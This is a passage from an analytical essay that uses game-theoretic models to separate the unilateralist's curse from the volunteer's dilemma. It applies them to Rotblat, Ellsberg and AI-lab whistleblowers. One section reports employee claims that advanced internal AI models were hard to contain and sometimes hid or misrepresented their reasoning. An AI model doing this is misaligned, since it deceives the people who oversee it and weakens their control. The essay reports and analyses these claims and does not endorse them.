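| 0.2 | 73%, 34%; payoff 0.18 | 50%, 20%; payoff 0.14 |

At the highest of these costs, the insiders who reason badly do better than those who reason correctly. They overlook the evidence in their colleagues' silence, which makes them more willing to speak and almost exactly offsets their wish to leave the job to someone else. Their payoff is nearly as high as under the best common rule. If they read about the unilateralist's curse and correct their reasoning, but still bear the cost of speaking, they raise 50 per cent of warranted alarms instead of 73 per cent.

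The table partly supports David Hornbein's complaint in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that a general principle of conformity would add to the forces already holding people back, but only where those forces are strong. If speaking lowers the speaker's payoff by 0.05, correcting the mistake raises the average payoff from 0.13 to 0.19. The gain is larger if speaking doesn't lower the speaker's payoff at all.

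Speaking can also bring a reward, such as the credit scientists get for being first. Suppose each insider who raises the alarm gains 0.02 in credit, a fiftieth of what a warranted alarm is worth to her. It is then an equilibrium for all ten to follow their own evidence again, with false alarms 94 per cent of the time. If everyone behaves this way, a worried insider has only about a 2 per cent chance of being the only one to speak. She would almost certainly be wrong if she were, but this is so unlikely that even a tiny reward outweighs the risk.

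This is closer to the opposite of the volunteer's dilemma than the curse is. In the dilemma, a small private cost makes people leave a good act to others, while here a small private gain makes them join in a bad act because others will probably do it anyway. The unilateralist's curse needs no selfish motive, so this is not strictly an example of it, but the two would be hard to tell apart from outside the group.

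### Shared evidence

The ten insiders each have independent evidence. If they had all read the same test report instead, they would all make the same mistake, and the curse would disappear because ten insiders would be no more likely to act wrongly than one.

The dilemma does not. With a cost of 0.2, the ten raise a warranted alarm only 48 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and an unwarranted one 16 per cent of the time. Under the best common rule, those figures would be 73 and 24 per cent. When all the insiders know that their colleagues have seen the same worrying report, each has good reason to expect someone else to deal with it.

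*Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024) studies this effect in general. In its introductory example, Abe and Bob can each work on a project that may or may not be worth finishing. A good sign always means that the project is worth finishing, but either man may miss it. Suppose one person's work is enough, working costs 0.3, and a good project is worth 1 to each. If Abe sees the good sign and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Bob missed it, he will work. If their information becomes more alike and that chance falls to 20 per cent, he would rather rely on Bob.

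The effect reverses if the project needs both of them. Abe's work is then useful only if Bob works too, so Abe is more willing to start when he expects Bob to have seen the same sign. Basak and colleagues extend this to protests and find that more similar information encourages people to join when success needs many participants, but can discourage them when it needs few. A weak authoritarian government may therefore face larger protests if it restricts the press, because people then know less about what others have seen. The evidence they cite from real protests is mixed. Russian cities where people used the same online platform had more protests, but in an experiment in Hong Kong, learning that others would take part made people more tempted to stay at home.

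### Unequal stakes

In the model, a false alarm does as much harm as a warranted one does good. Suppose instead that a warranted alarm does ten times as much good as a false one does harm, and that speaking has no private cost. Even insiders who reason carefully then raise 99.5 per cent of warranted alarms and 77 per cent of unwarranted ones. A group that badly needs to avoid missing a danger should accept many false alarms, so these are not a sign of the curse. A private cost of 0.2 would lower the rate of warranted alarms only to 97 per cent, because it is now small compared with the benefit.

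Stakes this uneven still don't justify following only one's own evidence. If all ten insiders did that, a person in the decisive case would have one worrying piece of evidence against nine reassuring ones. By the calculation used for the HIV scientists, she should speak only if a warranted alarm does at least 3^8, or 6,561, times as much good as a false one does harm. The threshold in the other direction is much lower. If a false alarm does at least three times as much harm as a warranted one does good, nobody should speak on the basis of a single worrying result.

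The model also assumes that an alarm is worth the same to all ten. One reader of Hornbein's essay doubts that this was true of the Pentagon Papers, because most of the people who chose not to leak them had been involved in what the papers revealed.

### Not knowing how many others could speak

Each of the ten insiders in the model knows that nine others could raise the alarm. Whether more insiders raise more alarms or fewer depends on the cost of speaking. One insider deciding alone would raise 75 per cent of warranted alarms and 25 per cent of unwarranted ones. In equilibrium, ten insiders raise more of both if speaking has no cost, and fewer of both if it costs 0.2. At that cost, a very large group raises 46 per cent of warranted alarms and 19 per cent of unwarranted ones.

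A group whose members misjudge its size can fall into either failure. If speaking has a cost of 0.2 and each insider thinks that only one other person could speak, she will speak 60 per cent of the time when she is worried, which would be reasonable in a group of two. But if there are actually ten insiders, they raise a false alarm 80 per cent of the time. If there are two and each thinks there are ten, they raise a warranted alarm only 13 per cent of the time.

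People may not behave as the equilibrium predicts. In the largest groups of Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, about a fifth of people volunteered, far more than the theory predicts, though they knew for certain that volunteering would help. If insiders who are unsure also spoke a fifth of the time when worried, that would work well in a group of ten, because it is almost exactly the best common rule. In a group of a hundred, when nothing was wrong, someone would still raise the alarm 99 per cent of the time.

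## How to tell which failure one faces

A worried insider whose colleagues say nothing needs to know whether they disagree with her or are waiting for someone else to speak. She usually can't observe their reason, but she can work out how much weight to give their silence under each explanation.

### What nine silences are worth

The ten insiders in the earlier example face an even chance that an alarm is warranted, and each has evidence that is right 75 per cent of the time. One of them is worried, and on her own evidence the odds are 3 to 1 that the alarm is warranted.

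If every worried colleague would speak, a silent colleague must have seen reassuring evidence. That happens 25 per cent of the time when the alarm is warranted and 75 per cent of the time when it isn't, so each silence divides her odds by three:

3 × (0.25 / 0.75)^9 = 1 / 6,561

She should then conclude that she is almost certainly wrong.

Now suppose that only one worried colleague in ten would speak. A colleague stays silent 92.5 per cent of the time when the alarm is warranted (1 − 0.1 × 0.75) and 97.5 per cent of the time when it isn't. These figures are so close that each silence tells her very little:

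3 × (0.925 / 0.975)^9 = 1.87

Her odds are still about 1.9 to 1, or a 65 per cent chance that the alarm is warranted. In both cases, she has observed nine people saying nothing.

| Worried colleagues who would speak | Chance that the alarm is warranted, after nine silences |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 13% |
| All | 0.015% |

Her own worry and the nine silences cancel out when a little over a fifth of worried colleagues would speak.

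She will seldom know what share of her worried colleagues would speak up, but their silence is a clue. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her colleagues feel free to speak, in which case all the worried ones would, and that they are afraid, in which case only one in ten of the worried ones would. Each colleague's evidence is wrong a quarter of the time, so even when nothing is wrong, at least one of nine colleagues who felt free to speak would usually raise a false alarm. All nine would stay silent only 7.5 per cent of the time. Complete silence therefore raises the chance that they are afraid from 50 to 97 per cent, and the chance that the alarm is warranted is 63 per cent.

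That calculation assumes that the nine formed their views separately. In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that real people's information probably overlaps and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex. In a simple version, all nine rely on one analysis, which the worried insider has not seen and which is also right 75 per cent of the time. If every worried colleague would speak, their nine silences count as one, and the odds that she is right fall only to even instead of 1 to 6,561. If only one in ten would speak, the overlap hardly matters, and her chance of being right is 66 per cent instead of 65. But people who share an analysis will agree, which makes unanimous silence less surprising, so the chance that they are afraid rises only from 50 to 62 per cent.

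If her worry comes from that same analysis, and they interpret it as she does, she can infer nothing about the danger from their silence, only that they are unwilling to speak.

### Finding out why the others are quiet

*Do informed colleagues agree with her in private?* An honest answer is much stronger evidence than silence. If a colleague with separate evidence says privately that she is worried too, the odds go from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1. If the colleague says she isn't worried, they drop to even. When only one worried person in ten would speak publicly, about 21 silences provide as much evidence as one honest "I'm not worried". Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing evidence and reasoning as a first defence against the curse. Sharing can also reveal a volunteer's dilemma, though this is an inference from the two models, not something they propose. If several people say that somebody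 ought to speak but that they would rather not do it themselves, she is facing a volunteer's dilemma.

The answers can mislead her if she asks the wrong question or asks only people she expects to agree. Colleagues may agree that a system is dangerous but think that disclosing this would make things worse, so she should ask whether somebody ought to report it, and to whom. If she imagines their answers instead of asking, she is likely to overestimate how many share her view, which Bostrom and colleagues mention as a weakness of imagined votes.

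*Does acting harm the person who does it?* The harm her colleagues expect from speaking up, even if they are wrong about it, largely determines how many of them would speak if worried, and so which row of the table applies. Some colleagues have less to lose than others, so the silence of someone about to retire should make her doubt her concern more than the silence of someone whose visa depends on the job.

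When acting carries a high personal risk, she can learn less from others' silence and has to rely more on her own evidence, which may not be very good. The risk doesn't show that the others agree with her, since a colleague can be afraid of dismissal and also think the warning is wrong. It also doesn't show that the act is good, since people sometimes take great risks to do harm.

*Do the others know what she knows?* People who never saw the test result can't have judged it. If only three of the nine have seen it, and all three would speak if worried, her odds fall only to 1 in 9, not to 1 in 6,561. Her colleagues may also know something she doesn't. They may know that a repair is under way, or one of them may already have gone to a regulator in confidence, which she couldn't distinguish from silence.

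Being on a mailing list is poor evidence that someone has read the document. People who have read it may still be reassured by one another's calm, which is the pluralistic ignorance psychologists suspected in the smoke experiment. If so, their silence provides little independent information, even though they are fully informed.

*Could she consult the others without doing the disputed act?* If so, she has little excuse for guessing their views. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the disputed act may itself be sharing information. An employee unsure whether to tell a journalist something can discuss it with colleagues who already know the facts without leaking anything, but a scientist unsure whether to reveal a dangerous method can't ask the public without revealing it.

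A person deciding whether to consult others can be too open or too secretive. Even a vague question may tell an outsider that something is possible, which can be the most useful part of a secret. But an insider may also call a subject too dangerous to discuss with people who already know all about it, when she actually fears that her manager will hear she has been asking.

### When a wrong guess would do the most harm

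Even after asking these questions, she may not know which failure she faces. How sure she needs to be depends on the act she is considering.

How sure an insider should be before raising an alarm depends partly on whether a false alarm can be undone. Let B be the good that a warranted alarm does and H the harm that an unwarranted one does. Leaving aside any harm to the insider herself, speaking is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is warranted is above H / (H + B). If a false alarm is easy to correct and H is a tenth of B, the threshold is about 9 per cent. If it is hard to correct and H is ten times B, the threshold is about 91 per cent. An insider who is 65 per cent sure should therefore raise the alarm in the first case but not in the second.

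Bostrom and colleagues say that reversibility makes the curse milder but does not remove it. People waste effort undoing mistakes, the damage may occur before anybody notices, and those who disagree may keep reversing one another's work. A correction may also fail to restore the reputation of someone wrongly accused. The test is most misleading when she applies it only to speaking, because silence can also be permanent if the system goes on sale next week and people get hurt. While there is still time, though, she can wait a few days to ask another colleague and still be able to speak or stay silent.

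Another test is whether the act lets others decide or settles the matter for them. An employee who reports confidentially to a regulator leaves the decision to someone who can investigate her claim and reject it, whereas posting the same document online decides the matter for everybody. This test is an inference, though it resembles Armstrong's point that the curse matters less when a later stage of drug testing can catch a mistake. Leaving the decision to others helps under either diagnosis. If her colleagues were only waiting for someone to act, her report ends the wait, and if she is wrong, the regulator can catch the mistake before it affects everyone.

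The test fails if the recipient can't or won't act. Engineers at General Motors reported the faulty ignition switch to one committee after another, and the cars stayed on the road. The test also fails if the recipient can pass the material on. Bostrom and colleagues note that sensitive information is more likely to be published the more journalists have it, because only one outlet needs to favour publishing. Someone who gives a document to five newspapers and asks each to use its judgement creates a new unilateralist's curse among the five.

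*Whose judgement counts?* Nine silent colleagues may be the wrong people to consult. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who are able to take a step that would affect millions. Two of the three favour it, so a vote among them would approve it, even though almost everyone affected is against it. They also note that some people lack the power to act only because they decided the act was wrong and so never acquired the means. Leaving them out biases the vote towards acting. A company's staff may instead be biased against raising an alarm about its product, since people who thought it too dangerous may have refused to work there.

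There are also arguments for excluding some parties from the vote. If four of five countries agree to abide by a vote on cooling the planet, and the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth vote. Bostrom and colleagues do not settle who should be included.

The hydrogen bomb example shows why it matters which failure one faces. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, arguing that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small security elite. They accepted that publication might help other countries build the bomb. A vote among the governments that knew the secret would have gone against publication. But those governments also had an interest in keeping the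 weapon to themselves, so their silence was not a neutral judgement about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether publication was a mistake.

The danger in this test is obvious. Anyone who loses one imaginary vote can look for a group that would have voted differently.

### The airborne virus

The case of the imaginary scientists with the airborne HIV variant is the clearest of the hard examples, because Bostrom and colleagues specify what everyone thinks. The dissenter knows that his informed colleagues think publication is too risky, so he doesn't have to interpret their silence. He would lose little by publishing, and nobody could undo it, so he should keep quiet.

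The more dangerous a scientist believes the virus to be, the more reason he has to say nothing, which is the opposite of how worry affected the ten insiders. The laboratory's silence is therefore a sign that its scientists are worried, though an outsider might take it to mean that nobody is.

The dissenter's best remaining argument is that a handful of virologists have no special right to settle a question that affects the whole world. But he can't ask everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues explain in a note to the working paper that outsiders don't know the method, and telling them would amount to publishing it. They suggest that the scientists instead imagine that other people knew the method, and ask whether a majority of those people would vote to release it in the actual world, where few people know it. The vote has to be about the actual world because in the imagined one the secret is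 already out, so voting on whether to release it there would be pointless.

This is ingenious but insufficient, because the dissenter has to guess how strangers would vote, using the same judgement that led him to disagree with every expert who has seen the evidence. If his colleagues imagine the vote differently, they will still disagree. It is safer to consult a few outsiders who can keep the secret, as a group of scientific journals agreed in 2003 to do with papers that could be misused.

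### Rotblat and the bomb

Joseph Rotblat's decision in 1939 to tell others that an atomic bomb might be possible is harder to classify. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he kept the idea to himself until war broke out and then "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project. Other sources complicate both claims.

Rotblat did consult somebody before the war. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he described visiting his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, in Poland in August 1939 and showing him some rough calculations. Wertenstein couldn't see anything wrong with them. When Rotblat asked whether he ought to work on such a weapon, Wertenstein said that this was a matter for Rotblat's own conscience, but that he himself would not. Rotblat later felt that he shouldn't have burdened another person with the question.

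So he had tested his reasoning, at very little risk, on someone able to judge it, who agreed with his physics but came close to opposing the project. The German conquest of Poland then changed his mind. He also had outside evidence, because a German scientific journal had already published an article mentioning military uses. According to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, he raised the subject in November with James Chadwick, who ran the Liverpool laboratory where he worked. Three days later Chadwick told him they would go ahead, in secret.

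The word "unilaterally" is also too strong. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* says that two other physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, were working on the same question without Rotblat's knowledge. In 1940 they wrote a memorandum concluding that such a weapon was probably feasible, and British scientists formed a committee on the subject that March. According to the Department of Energy, the committee based its 1941 report on the Liverpool experiments and other research. If Rotblat had kept quiet, the project would very probably have started anyway.

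By these tests, Rotblat mostly faced the unilateralist's curse. Telling Chadwick demanded little of Rotblat, apart from what he called mental torture, and he hesitated because he was unsure whether the bomb would do good or harm. Chadwick was free to refuse, so Rotblat formally left the decision to someone else, but Chadwick was one physicist in a country at war, and the people a bomb might kill had no say. Rotblat could learn almost nothing from other people's silence. He assumed that others had seen the same possibility, but he couldn't tell whether they were keeping quiet out of conscience or already working in secret, as Frisch and Peierls turned out to be.

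Rotblat later had a better opportunity to learn why others did not act. He left the American bomb project at Los Alamos in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and wondered why colleagues with the same original motive stayed. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, reports what they told him. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let other people decide.

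One person could not settle the matter by resigning, since the project continued without him. But his list is useful because so little of it fits either model. Only the scientists who feared for their careers resemble people in a volunteer's dilemma, and only those who wanted to defeat Japan first had clearly weighed the question and reached a different answer. If colleagues are silent merely because they are curious or indifferent, their silence should not change a worried insider's estimate of the odds.

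The list is limited as evidence. The authorities forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons once he had announced that he was leaving, so he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones. Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of his departure were far more complicated than the moral account Rotblat published forty years later. When Rotblat explained to an interviewer in 1989 why he alone left, he said that in a large group "there's bound to be somebody who is at one end of the spectrum", which is close to the logic of the curse.

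### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Bostrom and colleagues presume, without offering evidence, that most people with access to the Pentagon Papers saw no public benefit in leaking them. The tests show why this is hard to establish.

According to POV's *In Context*, 36 people worked on the study, including Daniel Ellsberg. Some people in his circle shared his view of the war. In 1969 he and several other analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, signed a letter to the *New York Times* about it. Jones, in *Letter from John Paul Vann to Daniel Ellsberg, November 18, 1969*, notes that Ellsberg's mentor from Vietnam was surprised to see insiders criticise government policy so openly. A commenter on the newsletter ChinaTalk claims to have been the first scholar brought into the study, to have signed the letter and to have testified for Ellsberg at his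 trial. The commenter also says that RAND's management pressed some of the critics to resign. The available version of the comment is anonymous, so it deserves limited weight.

Speaking out was clearly risky. Anthony Russo, who helped Ellsberg copy the papers, had argued without success to his superiors at RAND that a colleague's reports in favour of bombing were fabricated, according to The Intercept (2015). Ellsberg says in *Eulogy for Tony Russo* that RAND dismissed Russo over his classified reports, which described torture by South Vietnamese forces. Leaking the papers exposed both men to decades in prison. Because the risk was so high, the silence of others who had access is very weak evidence that they thought a leak would be wrong.

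The analysts who signed the letter against the war did not necessarily want a leak. They had shown that they would take some risk, but they leaked nothing. They may have stopped there because prison is much worse than an angry employer, or because they thought it right to criticise a war in public but wrong to give away secret documents. Their letter shows that they agreed about the war, but Ellsberg needed to know what they thought about the leak.

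Ellsberg first tried several steps that left the decision to others. By his own account, reproduced on the library site LibraryAware, he spent two years briefing officials and advising presidential candidates before he copied the study and gave it to Senator William Fulbright. *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in "Secrets"*, an extract from his memoir, shows that he also gave parts of it to researchers at a left-wing institute. He turned to the *New York Times* after Congress had failed to release it. By then he had good evidence that the milder steps weren't working, but he had also begun to lose control of the material. Neil Sheehan, the reporter who obtained the papers for the *Times*, lied to him while doing so, according to The Intercept (2023). Even a source who carefully chooses a single recipient can't count on controlling what happens next.

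The remaining reply is that Ellsberg's imagined vote could include outsiders. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the American public and opponents of the war abroad might have valued the leak most.

As stated, this reply is too convenient, since it adds opponents of the war because they would have voted for release. The public has a stronger claim that doesn't depend on how it would have voted. Americans were fighting the war and paying for it, and the study showed that their government had misled them about it. Many of the people with clearance had helped to make or defend the policy that the papers exposed, which is a reason to discount their judgement even if they were sincere.

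Together, the tests make Ellsberg's case look more like a volunteer's dilemma than the curse. He could infer little from his colleagues' silence, and he had tried giving the decision to people with the authority to take it. This conclusion is uncertain because nobody seems to have established what the other people with access thought of leaking, and he couldn't have asked many of them without giving himself away.

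### The trouble with judging one's own case

These ways of telling the two failures apart may be too easy to manipulate, because the same silence from nine colleagues is consistent with more than one flattering explanation. Someone eager to act can tell herself that the others are merely afraid, while someone who is afraid can call her own silence humility.

An insider who does this calculation can choose the assumptions that support what she already wants to do and still believe she has been rigorous. If she assumes that one worried colleague in ten would speak, she gets a 65 per cent chance that the alarm is warranted, but if she assumes that they all would, she gets almost zero. Her starting assumption about fear also matters. If she begins with a 10 per cent chance that her colleagues are afraid, instead of 50 per cent, the chance that the alarm is warranted after nine silences is about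 50 per cent instead of 63.

This also applies to people who act on conscience. The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?*, an admiring review of Ellsberg's memoir, warns that his understanding of his relations with other people is "at least open to question", and says the signs of this come from Ellsberg himself. Much of what is known about his colleagues comes from him and his friends.

The objection is right that introspection can't settle which failure one faces, but several of the tests concern facts that another person could check. The table lists the tests and their sources.

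| Test | What she can check outside her own head | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Do informed colleagues agree in private? | What they say when she asks them | Bostrom and colleagues, as a defence against the curse; its use to detect a volunteer's dilemma is an inference |
| Does the person who acts bear the cost? | What happened to people who spoke before; contracts and laws | Diekmann's game includes the cost; using it to weigh silence is an inference |
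| Do the others know what she knows? | Who received the document or attended the meeting | Inference |
| Could she ask without doing the disputed act? | Whether the people she would ask already have the information | Bostrom and colleagues |
| Can anyone undo it? | Whether a correction would reach the same people in time | Bostrom and colleagues |
| Does it let others decide? | Whether the recipient can investigate, refuse and keep a secret | Inference, close to a point of Armstrong's |
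| Whose judgement counts? | Who would be affected, but no fact settles whose view should prevail | Bostrom and colleagues |

Evidence about whether people are punished for speaking is the most useful for catching an eager insider. If she believes her colleagues are frightened, she should be able to name somebody who suffered for speaking, or a contract term that threatens punishment for it. Russo's dismissal was one example. If previous critics kept their jobs and were promoted, "they're all afraid" is probably an excuse, though a few people may be afraid without good reason.

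For a frightened insider, asking colleagues in private is the better check. Deferring to them makes sense only if they have a view. If she could safely have asked them but never asked any, and doesn't know whether they have read the report, she isn't deferring to their judgement, because she doesn't know what it is.

Before the private conversations, either of them can write down what she expects to hear and which answers would change her mind, so that she is less likely to misread what she hears. If no answer would change her mind, she has already decided. She can also describe the facts to someone outside the group who is bound to secrecy, such as a lawyer, without revealing which way she leans. That person may misjudge the technical evidence, but has no career to protect at the company and nothing to gain from the disclosure.

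## AI insiders: which failure their choices resemble

If an insider thinks her colleagues are too afraid to speak, she should be able to say what they fear. Until May 2024, an OpenAI employee could have pointed to the company's exit paperwork.

### What speaking out has cost

OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the promise had no end date and covered even criticism based on public facts. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

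Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in the spring of 2024, refused. By his estimate, the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. In return he got only the freedom to criticise the company later.

When the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them, so Kokotajlo no longer stood to lose his equity. The promise also freed people who had signed and kept quiet. Exposing the agreements was therefore a public good for everyone who had left, and each of them could hope that someone else would do it.

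Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, and that another AI company could propose similar terms. The threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose. How much a former employee's silence reveals about her opinion therefore depends on when she left and what she signed. Someone who left OpenAI under the old terms may have stayed quiet just to keep her savings, so her silence at the time reveals very little, though silence since the promise is somewhat better evidence.

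Evidence from other industries suggests that people who speak out often suffer for it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. In each range below, the lower figure counts only confirmed cases and the higher one adds unclear cases.

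| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation of some kind | 57–67% |
| Lost her job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

These figures may not describe the risk to an ordinary employee. The lists favour famous cases, and the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded. Favouring famous cases could bias the figures in either direction. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, which would inflate them, but an employer who ruins a complainer early enough may stop the case from becoming famous. Even if the lists were representative, with only 30 cases, chance could shift the retaliation figure by about 18 percentage points either way.

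Beri and Baker also looked at what had discouraged these people before they spoke. At least 43 per cent feared retaliation, at least 47 per cent feared losing social standing, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. This doubt lowers the benefit of speaking rather than adding a private cost, but it makes a volunteer's dilemma worse in the same way, because the players respond to the ratio of cost to benefit. If a call to the electricity company had only an even chance of bringing a repair crew, however many people rang, the chance that nobody in a street of ten households would call would rise from 17 to 36 per cent.

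Beri and Baker expect the personal sacrifice to be especially large in AI, because the jobs pay so well and the industry is so close-knit. An insider can reduce that sacrifice by choosing a different way to speak, but the choice also changes how much damage she does if she is wrong.

### A resignation in public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. In a post on X he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested.

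Coxon gave away no technical secrets. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake.

Outsiders usually have to guess what a whistleblower's colleagues think in private, but some evidence of what Coxon's colleagues thought came out within days. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. In the same article, another is quoted as writing that he "took the group chat public", and called that a good thing. Coxon had written that senior people chose careful words for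 the press and expressed fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

These employees had a group chat and knew that others were worried, unlike the people in the smoke-filled waiting room, who may have taken one another's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Yet few of the employees had expressed concern in public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had been very scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. Leahy has a cause to promote, but his explanation fits what happened next. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon while keeping his job. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then gave warnings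 of their own. If they had kept quiet because they thought the danger was small, a colleague's resignation would probably not have led them to speak.

By the tests in the previous section, Coxon's act therefore looks more like volunteering in a volunteer's dilemma than like the unilateralist's curse. The volunteer's dilemma doesn't fit perfectly, because insiders had warned the public before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote that Coxon was repeating what others had said in one form or another. A second call to the electricity company is wasted if the first brings a repair crew. But earlier warnings about AI had not satisfied the people who gave them, so another could still be useful.

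Coxon may have given people another reason to believe the warning, since he could say he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. The model of ten insiders shows why that might matter. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that an alarm would be warranted or unwarranted, and then hears one.

| How the ten insiders behave | Chance that an alarm is warranted, once an outsider hears it |
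|---|---|
| Each follows her own evidence; speaking is free | 52% |
| Each considers what silence means; speaking is free | 66% |
| Each considers what silence means; speaking costs 0.2 | 71% |

When somebody nearly always raises an alarm, an outsider learns almost nothing from hearing one. If raising an alarm requires a personal sacrifice, each alarm is more believable, but the group also raises fewer of the warranted ones. The sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong.

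The curse may also be at work. A person who resigns over a danger is likely to be among those who rate it highest, and outsiders should allow for this. The messages from the group chat don't remove the problem, because an employee who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to join that chat or show it to a reporter. According to The Next Web, plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower than Hubinger does, and some put it at effectively zero. Some of the silence before September was probably honest disagreement.

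Even an employee who is right about a danger may misjudge what her company can do about it. In the week Coxon resigned, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The Irish Times reported that the companies feared that agreeing to pause together could break competition law, and that Chinese start-ups had competitive models. Someone who trains models may know little about any of this. Coxon could give a warning by himself, but neither he nor any single company could have slowed the industry alone.

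A vague or mistaken warning also does harm, some of it to people who speak up later. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), and a writer for PC Gamer called the letter "one of the wackiest letters you'll ever read". People also remember failed predictions. Discussing Coxon's resignation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who in 2023 had been certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

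Each general warning makes the next insider a little harder to believe. An unselfish insider would take that into account, but the most alarmed person is the most likely to think her warning is worth the loss of credibility. A mild version of the unilateralist's curse therefore applies even to general warnings. It stays mild because other people can question, answer or ignore the warning.

### More than two dozen anonymous sources

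Eleven weeks after Coxon resigned, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

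In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow model releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed training one recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that employees are worried. Their replies concern whether the companies are responding well enough, which an outsider cannot settle by comparing an unnamed employee's fears with a spokesperson's assurances.

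Anonymity makes speaking less risky, so it reduces the volunteer's dilemma, but it also encourages false alarms. In the model of ten insiders, removing the penalty for speaking more than doubled the rate of false alarms and made each alarm slightly less believable. Some risk remains, because an employer may identify an anonymous source. Four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and all obtained it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker add that being named can offer some protection, since it makes retaliation easier for others to see.

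The number of sources is the best argument against a simple diagnosis of the curse, because the article doesn't depend on one unusually frightened person. But some of the sources work outside the two companies, and if the companies had, say, 4,000 technical staff between them, even two dozen would be well under 1 per cent. Almost everyone else could disagree. The sources may also have formed their views from the same few internal tests, in which case they would amount to far fewer than two dozen independent opinions. Readers can't check this, but Mills may be able to, because she knows who the sources are.

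The sources agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of control, while others weren't convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about whether to keep future models for internal use only. An insider who read the article would learn that many others shared her concern, which is useful if she had been afraid to ask. But she could not conclude that they supported any particular step.

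The article does not appear to give outsiders a way to do anything dangerous. Its main risk is that it could encourage rivals to move faster, or investors to demand a release, by reporting that two companies have far more powerful models than they have released. The sources wanted the opposite, but they couldn't control which of their facts would matter most to readers.

### The account that OpenAI did not report

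The people in the last two cases warned about what AI might do in the future. In June 2025, OpenAI employees had to decide whether to report a particular person.

Both sides agree on the main events. OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content, employees reviewed it, and the company banned the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that Canadian police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack. OpenAI then discovered that the attacker had opened a second account.

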